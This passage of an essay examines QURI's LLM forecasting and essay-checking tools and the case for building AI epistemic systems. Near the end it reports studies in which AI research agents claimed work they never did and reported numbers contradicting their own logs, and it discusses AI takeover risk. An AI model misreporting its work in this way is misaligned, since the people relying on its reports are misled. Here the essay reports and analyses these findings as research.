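QURI warned users not to trust the default distributions or the key assumptions. QURI had no quantitative measure of quality, partly because nobody knows the true cost-effectiveness of most things people ask about. The LLM's estimates were often highly overconfident, even though the prompts warned against this, and they left out important considerations. One model estimated that smoking would bring a teenager $500 to $2,000 a year in "positive social capital". QURI called that estimate "clearly overconfident", but included it to show that the system would make unconventional assumptions.

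Gooen noticed that it was sometimes very hard to get Claude to pick the best of several decisions. When he asked it to estimate each decision's impact and rank them, it did so immediately. This makes Squiggle AI useful for questions that people avoid, but the ease of getting a number from an LLM is no evidence that the number is right.

Different runs of the same request often gave very different results. QURI recommended making two to four models of each question, and users can learn from the disagreement between them before averaging. If one run estimates a return of 5 to 20 and another estimates 0.5 to 2, at least one of the intervals must exclude the true value. The published examples show less of this variation because QURI typically picked each from two or three attempts.

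Some conclusions can hold even when the inputs are very rough. In one example, Squiggle AI compared giving $1 billion to the Against Malaria Foundation with spending it to restore Notre-Dame cathedral. It estimated 8 million quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted by health) for the malaria charity and 9,000 for the cathedral. The ratio is almost 900 to 1, so the ranking would stand even if the ratio were wrong by a factor of 100. The tool's most-tested example, a new bubble tea shop in Berkeley, is more sensitive to its inputs. The model usually shows an expected loss, but a modest change in rent or sales could turn that into a profit. For a decision like this, the user needs real data, which they must find elsewhere and paste in.

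### The case for Python

A commenter on the launch post questioned whether QURI needed its own language, since Python already has PyMC, a library for probabilistic models, and marimo, a notebook for running and sharing code. The commenter thought the two together could be just as interactive as Squiggle. PyMC might be somewhat clumsier for simple estimates, but it could handle more complex models, and marimo already offered free hosting and an AI assistant.

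Gooen replied that moving to a promising new project was risky. Marimo was about a year old and, as far as he could tell, two people ran it. Others had earlier urged QURI to adopt the languages Julia and OCaml, and QURI had been excited about ReasonML, which then "sort of fizzled out". He also said that Squiggle's interface suited this kind of estimation, that QURI could easily customise it, and that most of Squiggle AI's software would work with another language. The commenter pointed out that marimo had since raised $5 million. Gooen was also wary of depending on venture-funded tools.

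His argument about risk applies at least as strongly to Squiggle, which depended on a small nonprofit that has since stopped new development. LLMs also weaken the case for a special language, because they were trained on far more Python and aren't hindered by clumsy syntax. The better argument for Squiggle is that people still have to read the result. Another commenter described Squiggle's audience as people who are comfortable with probabilities but not with complex code, and suggested letting the language use Python behind the scenes. That would keep Squiggle readable and leave the heavier calculations to tools that many other people maintain.

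### How RoastMyPost checks an essay

RoastMyPost takes a document or the URL of a public post, runs the checks the user selects, and returns comments attached to particular passages. According to QURI's *Announcing RoastMyPost*, a review usually takes one to five minutes, and the tool works best on texts of 200 to about 10,000 words that make factual claims. At launch, it used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for nearly all its LLM requests and Perplexity for web searches.

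Most checks split the text into chunks. The system examines each chunk separately, often in parallel, and collects the comments. In the fallacy check, a final step compares the comments with the whole post, removes some of them and writes a summary. QURI also tried agents, which choose their own next steps, but found them much slower and more expensive for small gains.

| Check | Method | Main limits at launch |
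|---|---|---|
| Facts | Searches with Perplexity, then judges the claim | Limited context; covers only some claims because searches cost money |
| Fallacies | Claude compares the text with a list of error types | Too critical; doesn't search the web |
| Forecasts | Turns a stated probability into a question, makes its own forecast and flags large differences | Handles only yes-or-no forecasts; uses a very simple prompt |
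| Maths | Tries a calculator program, then asks an LLM if that fails | Mostly simple arithmetic |
| Links | Tests whether a website exists, without using an LLM | Many sites block the test; ignores whether the page is relevant |
| Spelling | A script chooses British or American spelling, then an LLM looks for mistakes | Often confuses the two spellings |

A calculator can show that a sum is wrong, but the forecast check can show only that an LLM disagrees with the author, who may be the better forecaster. A flag from the forecast check is therefore a reason to look at the number again, not proof that it is wrong.

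### What users found

Users had the most success using the tool to catch simple errors. One called it excellent at spelling and typos, and thought LLMs usually miss these because they infer what the writer meant. Another used it to find two real problems in a post: a repeated "the" and a technical error about which operations in a language model run in parallel. A user who evaluates research found it helpful for that work, though the number of overlapping comments could be overwhelming.

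The false alarms were more troublesome. Several authors found that RoastMyPost flagged claims in an introduction as unsupported when the rest of the post supported them. It labelled one claim unscientific although the author had quoted it to criticise it. It also flagged a correct statement about the numbers of farmed shrimps and chickens, apparently because it confused the number killed with the number alive at one time. In another essay, the fallacy check reported that GPT-5 and Grok 4 did not exist. A newer LLM would get those two right but could make the same mistake about models released after its own training, unless it searched the web.

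A user on the EA Forum explained why such mistakes matter even if most verdicts are right. Authors don't benefit from hearing that their true claims are true, and nearly all the flags this user opened were for passages that needed no edit. This can happen even with a fairly good checker. Suppose an essay makes 50 claims, of which 2 are false, and the checker is right about 90% of both the true and the false ones. On average it will flag 1.8 false claims and 4.8 true ones, so nearly three-quarters of its flags will be wrong. This proportion is higher for more careful authors, because they make fewer false claims.

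Another user found it more useful overall to give the essay to Claude with a prompt. Gooen answered a similar question by saying that RoastMyPost uses specialised code for some checks and lets people rerun evaluations and compare them with earlier ones. He accepted that these features would not necessarily make it better than a person's own system, and that it probably had no great advantage for advice on clear writing.

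### Cost, context and tuning

Gooen agreed with much of the criticism. He had tuned the system to show too many possible errors rather than too few, and recommended it for flagging passages that a person would then review. He had already scaled back the fallacy check, which he called "very overzealous", and advised one user to skip it. More searches could fix some of the factual mistakes, but would cost more. He had tried Claude Opus 4.5, a more powerful model, on the fallacy check and found the results somewhat better but much more expensive. He guessed that a deep review by an agent might cost $10 to $50 for every 5,000 words, on top of the work of building it.

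Gooen blamed many of the errors on chunking, since an LLM that sees only an introduction can't know what comes later. A user suggested checking each suspected fallacy again against the full post. Gooen replied that the system already did this, but the step needed much more tuning. Missing context therefore can't be the whole explanation. RoastMyPost's "EA Epistemic Auditor" reads the entire post at once, and a philosophy blogger who had used it and another evaluator still complained of "hidden assumptions" that the post had explicitly addressed. The blogger did find the comments somewhat useful for seeing how readers might misunderstand the text.

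These reports come from a small number of people who chose to comment, and they don't give an error rate. A developer could get one by planting mistakes in sound essays, then counting how many the tool finds and how many correct passages it flags. Running a plain Claude prompt on the same essays would show whether the scaffolding improves the results.

### Longterm Wiki

In 2026 Gooen's main project was Longterm Wiki, a knowledge base on the organisations, debates and track records of the AI safety field, according to *Ozzie Gooen*, a profile by the technology nonprofit Foresight Institute. The wiki's page on Squiggle, in a version last edited on 29 January 2026, contains the sort of mistakes RoastMyPost was meant to catch. The "Official Website" link leads to Wiktionary's entry for "squiggle", and the "Wikipedia" link leads to an article on *Mr. Squiggle*, an Australian children's television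 programme. The correct website appears further down. Longterm Wiki also lists five ways to write a normal distribution as "all equivalent", although two have a standard deviation of 2 and the other three have a standard deviation of about 3. RoastMyPost's link check would probably have passed both wrong links, because it tests only whether a page exists.

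## Whether such systems are worth building

Gooen makes his case for building LEPs across the 2024 post and *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, not in a single formal argument. It depends on five claims: better forecasts would prevent mistakes, LLMs can learn strategic judgement, people would use the results, small nonprofits can contribute, and the benefits outweigh the dangers. Someone could accept that AI now forecasts about as well as the best people and still doubt most of these claims.

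### Better forecasts would prevent mistakes

Gooen reasoned that people who could forecast much better would make few foreseeable mistakes. Somebody about to start talking to a chatbot could see a forecast that the relationship would be unhealthy, and decide against it. Voters who trusted the predictions could learn that a candidate would predictably be terrible. He also expected investors and inventors to take on more radical projects, because they could spot the bad ones sooner.

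Gooen thought capable organisations would also coordinate better, mainly by foreseeing and avoiding destructive standoffs. His evidence was the long decline in violence described in *The Better Angels of Our Nature*. That decline has many possible causes, such as wealth and stronger states, so it is weak evidence about the effects of forecasting. Accurate forecasts also serve whatever goal the user has. One of Gooen's own examples was a religious family that learns how to ensure, with great certainty, that its children stay religious, which he called "perhaps dangerous".

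The commenter on the 2024 post who doubted that LLM forecasts would be used in live decisions gave the example of an agreement that the US has tried for two decades to get a foreign government to sign. A forecast puts the chance of it signing within a year at 10%. Only the executive can sign, but a new ambassador instead meets every member of parliament and tells them that the US would owe them for their public support. The government signs a year later.

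Gooen conceded that some forms of human invention would be hard to beat for some time. But he thought LLMs could automate much generic strategic work, such as some of what hedge fund researchers do, and he noted that forecasting systems are useful even though they do little to generate ideas. The 10% forecast in the example may have been good, since about one in ten events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance will happen, but it didn't indicate what the ambassador should do.

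The commenter proposed giving forecasters a mix of options from LLMs and people, and comparing how likely they think each is to succeed. A second measure would score how closely each option resembles earlier attempts at similar problems. The test would be cheap to run, and the organisers could hide who wrote each option. However, it measures only what forecasters expect, and they might have marked down the ambassador's plan because nobody had tried it. A stronger test would take organisations with the same problem, such as 60 schools with poor attendance, randomly assign half to follow the LLM's plan and half the staff's, and compare the results. That works only for recurring decisions, where the commenter already expected LLMs to do better.

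### LLMs can learn strategic judgement

Gooen wanted an "AI Intellectual" to answer questions such as which public companies would benefit most from firing their chief executives. He thought this was feasible for two reasons. The writers his community trusts most, such as Scott Alexander, work mainly from public information, which an LLM can also read. He also estimated that most executives spend less than a fifth of their time on high-level strategy, so firms probably didn't choose them for being brilliant at it.

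Sceptics say that AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in maths and code, and that nobody can check strategic advice this way. Gooen answered that LLMs had also improved at the parts of programming that are hard to check, such as writing clear documentation and maintainable code. He suggested testing an AI by having it predict what particular experts would conclude after deliberation, play strategy games, and forecast both concrete and speculative questions. Testers could also look for contradictions, compare larger and smaller models' answers, and demand a detailed justification for any unexpected claim. A commenter doubted that such tests would give people enough confidence to use the system. Gooen replied that people should be equally suspicious of most humans, and predicted that most prominent people would refuse to take the tests.

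*CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) has since tried something close to his strategy-game check. LLM agents played *Civilization VI* against the game's built-in opponents and won 3 of 23 games. Although advised in their instructions to check every 20 turns how close anyone was to winning, the agents checked only every 30 to 75 turns, and in 8 of the 20 defeats they hadn't checked during the last 20 turns. They also scored only 48% to 66% on a measure of how many of their own short-term plans they carried out, though the measure doesn't distinguish forgetting a plan from sensibly changing it.

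This small pilot had no simple scripted player for comparison. It also suggests that a game is an awkward test of advice, because an agent can lose when it stops checking on its rivals, even if it would have answered questions about strategy well.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. It cites an experiment that all three worked on, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The experiment took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model credit. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the original authors, grading the results as conference reviewers, rejected both, with overall scores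 of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents mostly made mistakes of judgement. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the credit unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats and continued. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures. However, the sample is only two papers, and developers have since released stronger models. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own methods.

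*Into the Unknown* (Welleck 2026), a larger study, supports the same conclusion. It had nine agents each write 15 follow-ups to scientific papers. Scientists at US national laboratories supplied the research directions and the conditions each follow-up had to meet. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, mostly because they claimed work the agents never did or reported numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence. Missing one condition may be a small fault, but a system that invents evidence is worse than no system. Software can catch some of these failures by comparing a paper with the agent's logs, so the result also supports building more checks around LLMs.

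For now, the sceptics have the stronger case. AI's record on ordinary forecasting questions doesn't carry over to choosing a research plan or noticing that one has failed. Gooen's checks would help show when that changes, but most of them test for traits that accompany good strategy, such as consistency, and a system could have those traits and still give bad advice.

### People would use the results

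Gooen acknowledged the lack of demand, writing that forecasting organisations had struggled to produce estimates relevant to decisions, and that people often ignored the relevant ones. He saw this as a major reason there was so little money in public forecasting. He expected that if forecasts became 50% more accurate, many people would take a while to notice. He also thought that conventional wisdom was often decent, and that leaders' bad major decisions often came from conflicts of interest or stubbornness, when somebody was already recommending the right move.

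He used these points to argue that AI Intellectuals would not transform the world quickly, and that technology companies might therefore neglect them. But the same points weaken his claim that better forecasts would prevent mistakes, because a minister who has ignored correct warnings from three advisers may also ignore one from an AI.

Small improvements could still be worth paying for. Gooen guessed that a 20% better "big picture strategy" might raise an organisation's profits by only 0.5%. For a firm that earns $100 million a year, that is $500,000, which would pay for a great deal of LLM research. But a firm's profits can easily move by 10% from one year to the next, so it would have to pay for the advice without ever seeing the gain in its accounts.

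In a 2024 essay for Forethought, Lukas Finnveden explained why AI forecasts might catch on where human ones did not. Finnveden guessed that good forecasting habits are useful, but not so useful that an outsider who has them can beat experienced professionals, and professions are slow to change. AI developers, by contrast, already measure their systems numerically. AI will also eventually have many other advantages over human experts, so organisations will have strong reasons to switch. This argument addresses slow habits better than conflicts of interest, because a manager who doesn't want bad news can choose not to ask for a forecast. Kapoor and colleagues also expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit the pace of AI's effects more than capability does.

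Gooen's idea of building forecasts into other software avoids some of these problems. An insurer that handles thousands of unusual claims can measure what its errors cost, and nobody has to admit to having been wrong. This looks like the most promising market for LEPs, although it is a much more modest use than preventing wars.

### A small nonprofit can contribute

In 2024 Gooen thought that projects in this field were most likely to fail by having no impact. Companies would probably take the obvious opportunities. And if LLMs improved much faster than scaffolding, the software built around them, perhaps only the large AI developers could do useful work. For example, a nonprofit might write scaffolding that lets an LLM plan over long periods, and the next LLM might not need it. Gooen called whether LLMs would improve that much faster a crux, meaning a question whose answer would change what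 he thought worth doing.

Gooen expected ambitious LEPs to need a lot of scaffolding, but he listed its drawbacks. It is expensive to build and maintain, and he didn't expect anyone to create great scaffolding for a forecasting prize of less than $50,000. Users might settle on one or two systems and ignore the rest, however good their features. Early projects might also commit to a framework that soon goes out of date.

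Recent experiments give only hints about this crux. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different scaffolding, the agent still failed in much the same ways, which suggests that the first scaffolding wasn't the main problem. But they changed the model and the scaffolding together, so they couldn't separate the two effects. In *CivBench*, before Andrews and colleagues added their testing software and a shared playbook, only 4 of 19 games reached a natural end. This scaffolding may have helped the agents finish games, but the early runs weren't a controlled comparison.

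Finnveden accepted that outside groups can easily improve AI's epistemic abilities for a short time, but expected much of that work not to matter after a couple of years. The advice in the essay is to avoid two kinds of project:

- **Projects that more computing power will make unnecessary.** AI researchers call this the "bitter lesson": methods that exploit growing computing power tend to beat methods that build in human knowledge. Finnveden expected future forecasting systems to have no fixed series of steps.
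- **Projects that companies already have huge incentives to pursue.** Examples are better general-purpose agents and ways to train models on synthetic data.

By this standard, Squiggle AI's four fixed steps and its long instructions about a little-known language look vulnerable. Finnveden preferred forecasting benchmarks, automatic question writing and resolution, and experiments on which arguments help people reach the truth when answers are hard to check. Finnveden also suggested training models on data in chronological order, so that researchers could stop at different dates and test each model on later events that weren't in its training data. A developer must decide to do this before an expensive training run, so somebody has to show on small models that it doesn't harm their abilities.

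Even Finnveden's preferred projects can attract commercial competition. FutureSearch's question-writing system, for example, helped the field but left less for a nonprofit to do. Finnveden also saw value in temporary work if a demonstration persuades governments or AI companies to invest, and recommended starting some projects inside AI companies, where staff can use unreleased models. A nonprofit can help in these ways, but it needs to choose its projects much more carefully than if it built whatever today's LLMs can't do.

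### The benefits outweigh the dangers

One danger is that AI developers could use better forecasts and plans to build powerful AI faster. Gooen thought this was unlikely to be the net result, because it would require developers to become smarter about making AI without becoming much smarter about making it safe, even for their own benefit. He added that outside groups that could block the developers would presumably become smarter too. He was still unsure whether AI companies would be much better than everyone else at using the tools.

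Finnveden similarly argued that most of the risk of an AI takeover comes from "unforced errors". Finnveden's estimate of the probability of a takeover would fall by more than half if people had well-calibrated beliefs about the risk. Both arguments depend on ignorance being the main problem. But a company may understand the risk and still build a dangerous system because it expects its rivals to build one anyway. Gooen himself had blamed conflicts of interest for many bad decisions, and the race to build AI involves many such conflicts.

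Governments such as those of China or North Korea could also use LEPs to control their populations. Gooen guessed that gains elsewhere, including better Western governments, would outweigh this. He also worried that companies might know more about their customers than the customers know about themselves. He wanted governments to act against this and to make sure everyone shares in the advances.

One commenter on *6 (Potential) Misconceptions* saw some risk that strategic ability would be the last step towards an AI powerful enough to take over the world. The commenter suggested more passive systems that could replace academia as the leading judge of what is true. Gooen found this picture "too clean". He expected LLMs to improve at different aspects of strategy over a long time, with limited effects. He guessed that a firm with a 10% better strategist might become about 5% more effective each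 year. Over ten years, that would compound to a large but gradual lead of about 63%. He also expected "idiot savants" that are excellent at coding or finance but reason poorly about other important things. The agents in the Kirgis experiment, which did the engineering well but wrote poor papers, fit that description.

Gooen accepted the need for caution. He suggested making the systems slow and expensive and giving them little power to act. Developers could begin with an AI about twice as good as the top human intellectuals and use it to help decide what to do next, since one 100 times as good might be unsafe. Nobody can measure when an AI is twice as good, so this limit would be hard to enforce. He also saw little need to publicise such work outside his own community, which conflicts with his wish to spread the benefits widely.

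### Can the tools tell their makers when to stop?

Gooen argued in 2024 that a "self-enforcing loop" could cap the harm from well-intentioned work on these tools. Developers would use the tools to estimate whether further improvements were worth making, and would stop if the expected value became negative. The loop works only if the tools are already reliable on that question. Answering it requires long-range forecasts of what would happen if developers made the improvements and if they didn't, and AI has done worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

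Suppose further work would be harmful in 20% of cases, and the tool gives the right verdict 70% of the time, whether or not the work is harmful. When it recommends continuing, the work is harmful in about 10% of cases, so the tool has halved the risk. But when it recommends stopping, it is wrong 63% of the time. Developers who knew this would have a good excuse to ignore the warnings, and those whose jobs depend on the project would want one. Even if they stopped, a competitor might continue.

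The loop could therefore reduce the harm but wouldn't put a limit on it. An independent group could make the estimate using systems the developers didn't build. That would help with the conflict of interest, but the estimate would be just as hard to make.

### Epistemic lock-in

*A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In* (Gooen, 2025), published in March 2025 and labelled speculative fiction, describes a future in which accurate AI exists but most people prefer something else. It begins in 2028 and assumes that humanity broadly gets AI alignment right. Supporters of Donald Trump's MAGA movement typically use one reasoning AI, the far left another, and people in the middle often a third. Hedge funds and a few academics use a more accurate system, but it is slow, expensive and unpleasant to talk to, and few other people care that it does best in evaluations.

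At first, backers of the accurate system win money by betting against the others. Then all the systems come to agree on precise, near-term facts, which leaves less to bet on. The less accurate ones develop worldviews that are very hard to test, or in which the bets are invalid or unimportant. They compete to convert the undecided until most people are firmly attached to one system. Eventually, people let these systems manage their resources.

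The story reveals a gap in the case for LEPs, though it is not evidence that events will go this way. Forecasters build their records on questions that resolve fairly soon, and in the story every system ends up doing well on those. The lasting disagreements are about things that no forecasting score covers. An LEP could therefore win every forecasting tournament without attracting most of its potential users.

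Gooen left open how much of an advantage honest AI systems would have in persuading people. Finnveden's essay cites an encouraging test in which 2024 models seemed significantly better at persuading people of true things than of false ones. A company that trained its model to keep users loyal might get a different result. Gooen suggested that if lock-in is likely around the time transformative AI arrives, heavy investment in better epistemics could soon be worthwhile. The story better supports work on trust and distribution, since its accurate system already exists and fails because so few people want it.

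### QURI enters maintenance mode

Gooen announced the end of QURI's new work on 19 June 2026, the week before he was due to start working on AI safety at Google DeepMind. In *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* he wrote that he had recently felt "particularly constrained by compute budgets" and more concerned that transformative AI might arrive soon. He judged that the new job had a higher expected value for him than continuing QURI. QURI had mainly consisted of him for the previous year.

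Gooen had found this work hard to fund. A reader hoped to raise about $1 million over two years to continue QURI's mission, and Gooen replied that fundraising had not been trivial even though QURI had mostly asked for much less. The FTX Future Fund and later a forecasting fund at Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, had taken an interest, but both closed fairly quickly. He wrote that most funders in the effective altruism movement now focused on other areas, such as technical AI safety and biological risks. He thought money from Anthropic and similar sources might change this, but he hadn't seen it happen yet.

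The same reader asked why Guesstimate and Squiggle hadn't worked out as businesses. Gooen said the market was small and he was more motivated to help altruists and nonprofits than to pursue corporate customers. The scaffolding crux also applies to Squiggle, since Gooen wasn't sure it offered enough to support a large company now that more powerful LLMs were "changing the trade-offs around decision tools".

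None of this settles whether LEPs are worth building. Funders can neglect useful work, and one person's choice between two jobs depends on much more than the value of the idea. Gooen remained excited about the field and offered to advise other projects.

QURI will keep Guesstimate, RoastMyPost and Squiggle Hub (where people build and share Squiggle models) online. It will pay for hosting, install security updates and review outside contributions when it can. It will formally close two older projects, Foretold.io and Metaforecast, which have not worked for some time. QURI has no full-time employees left, but Gooen remains president of its board. The organization has enough committed funding for at least four years of basic maintenance.
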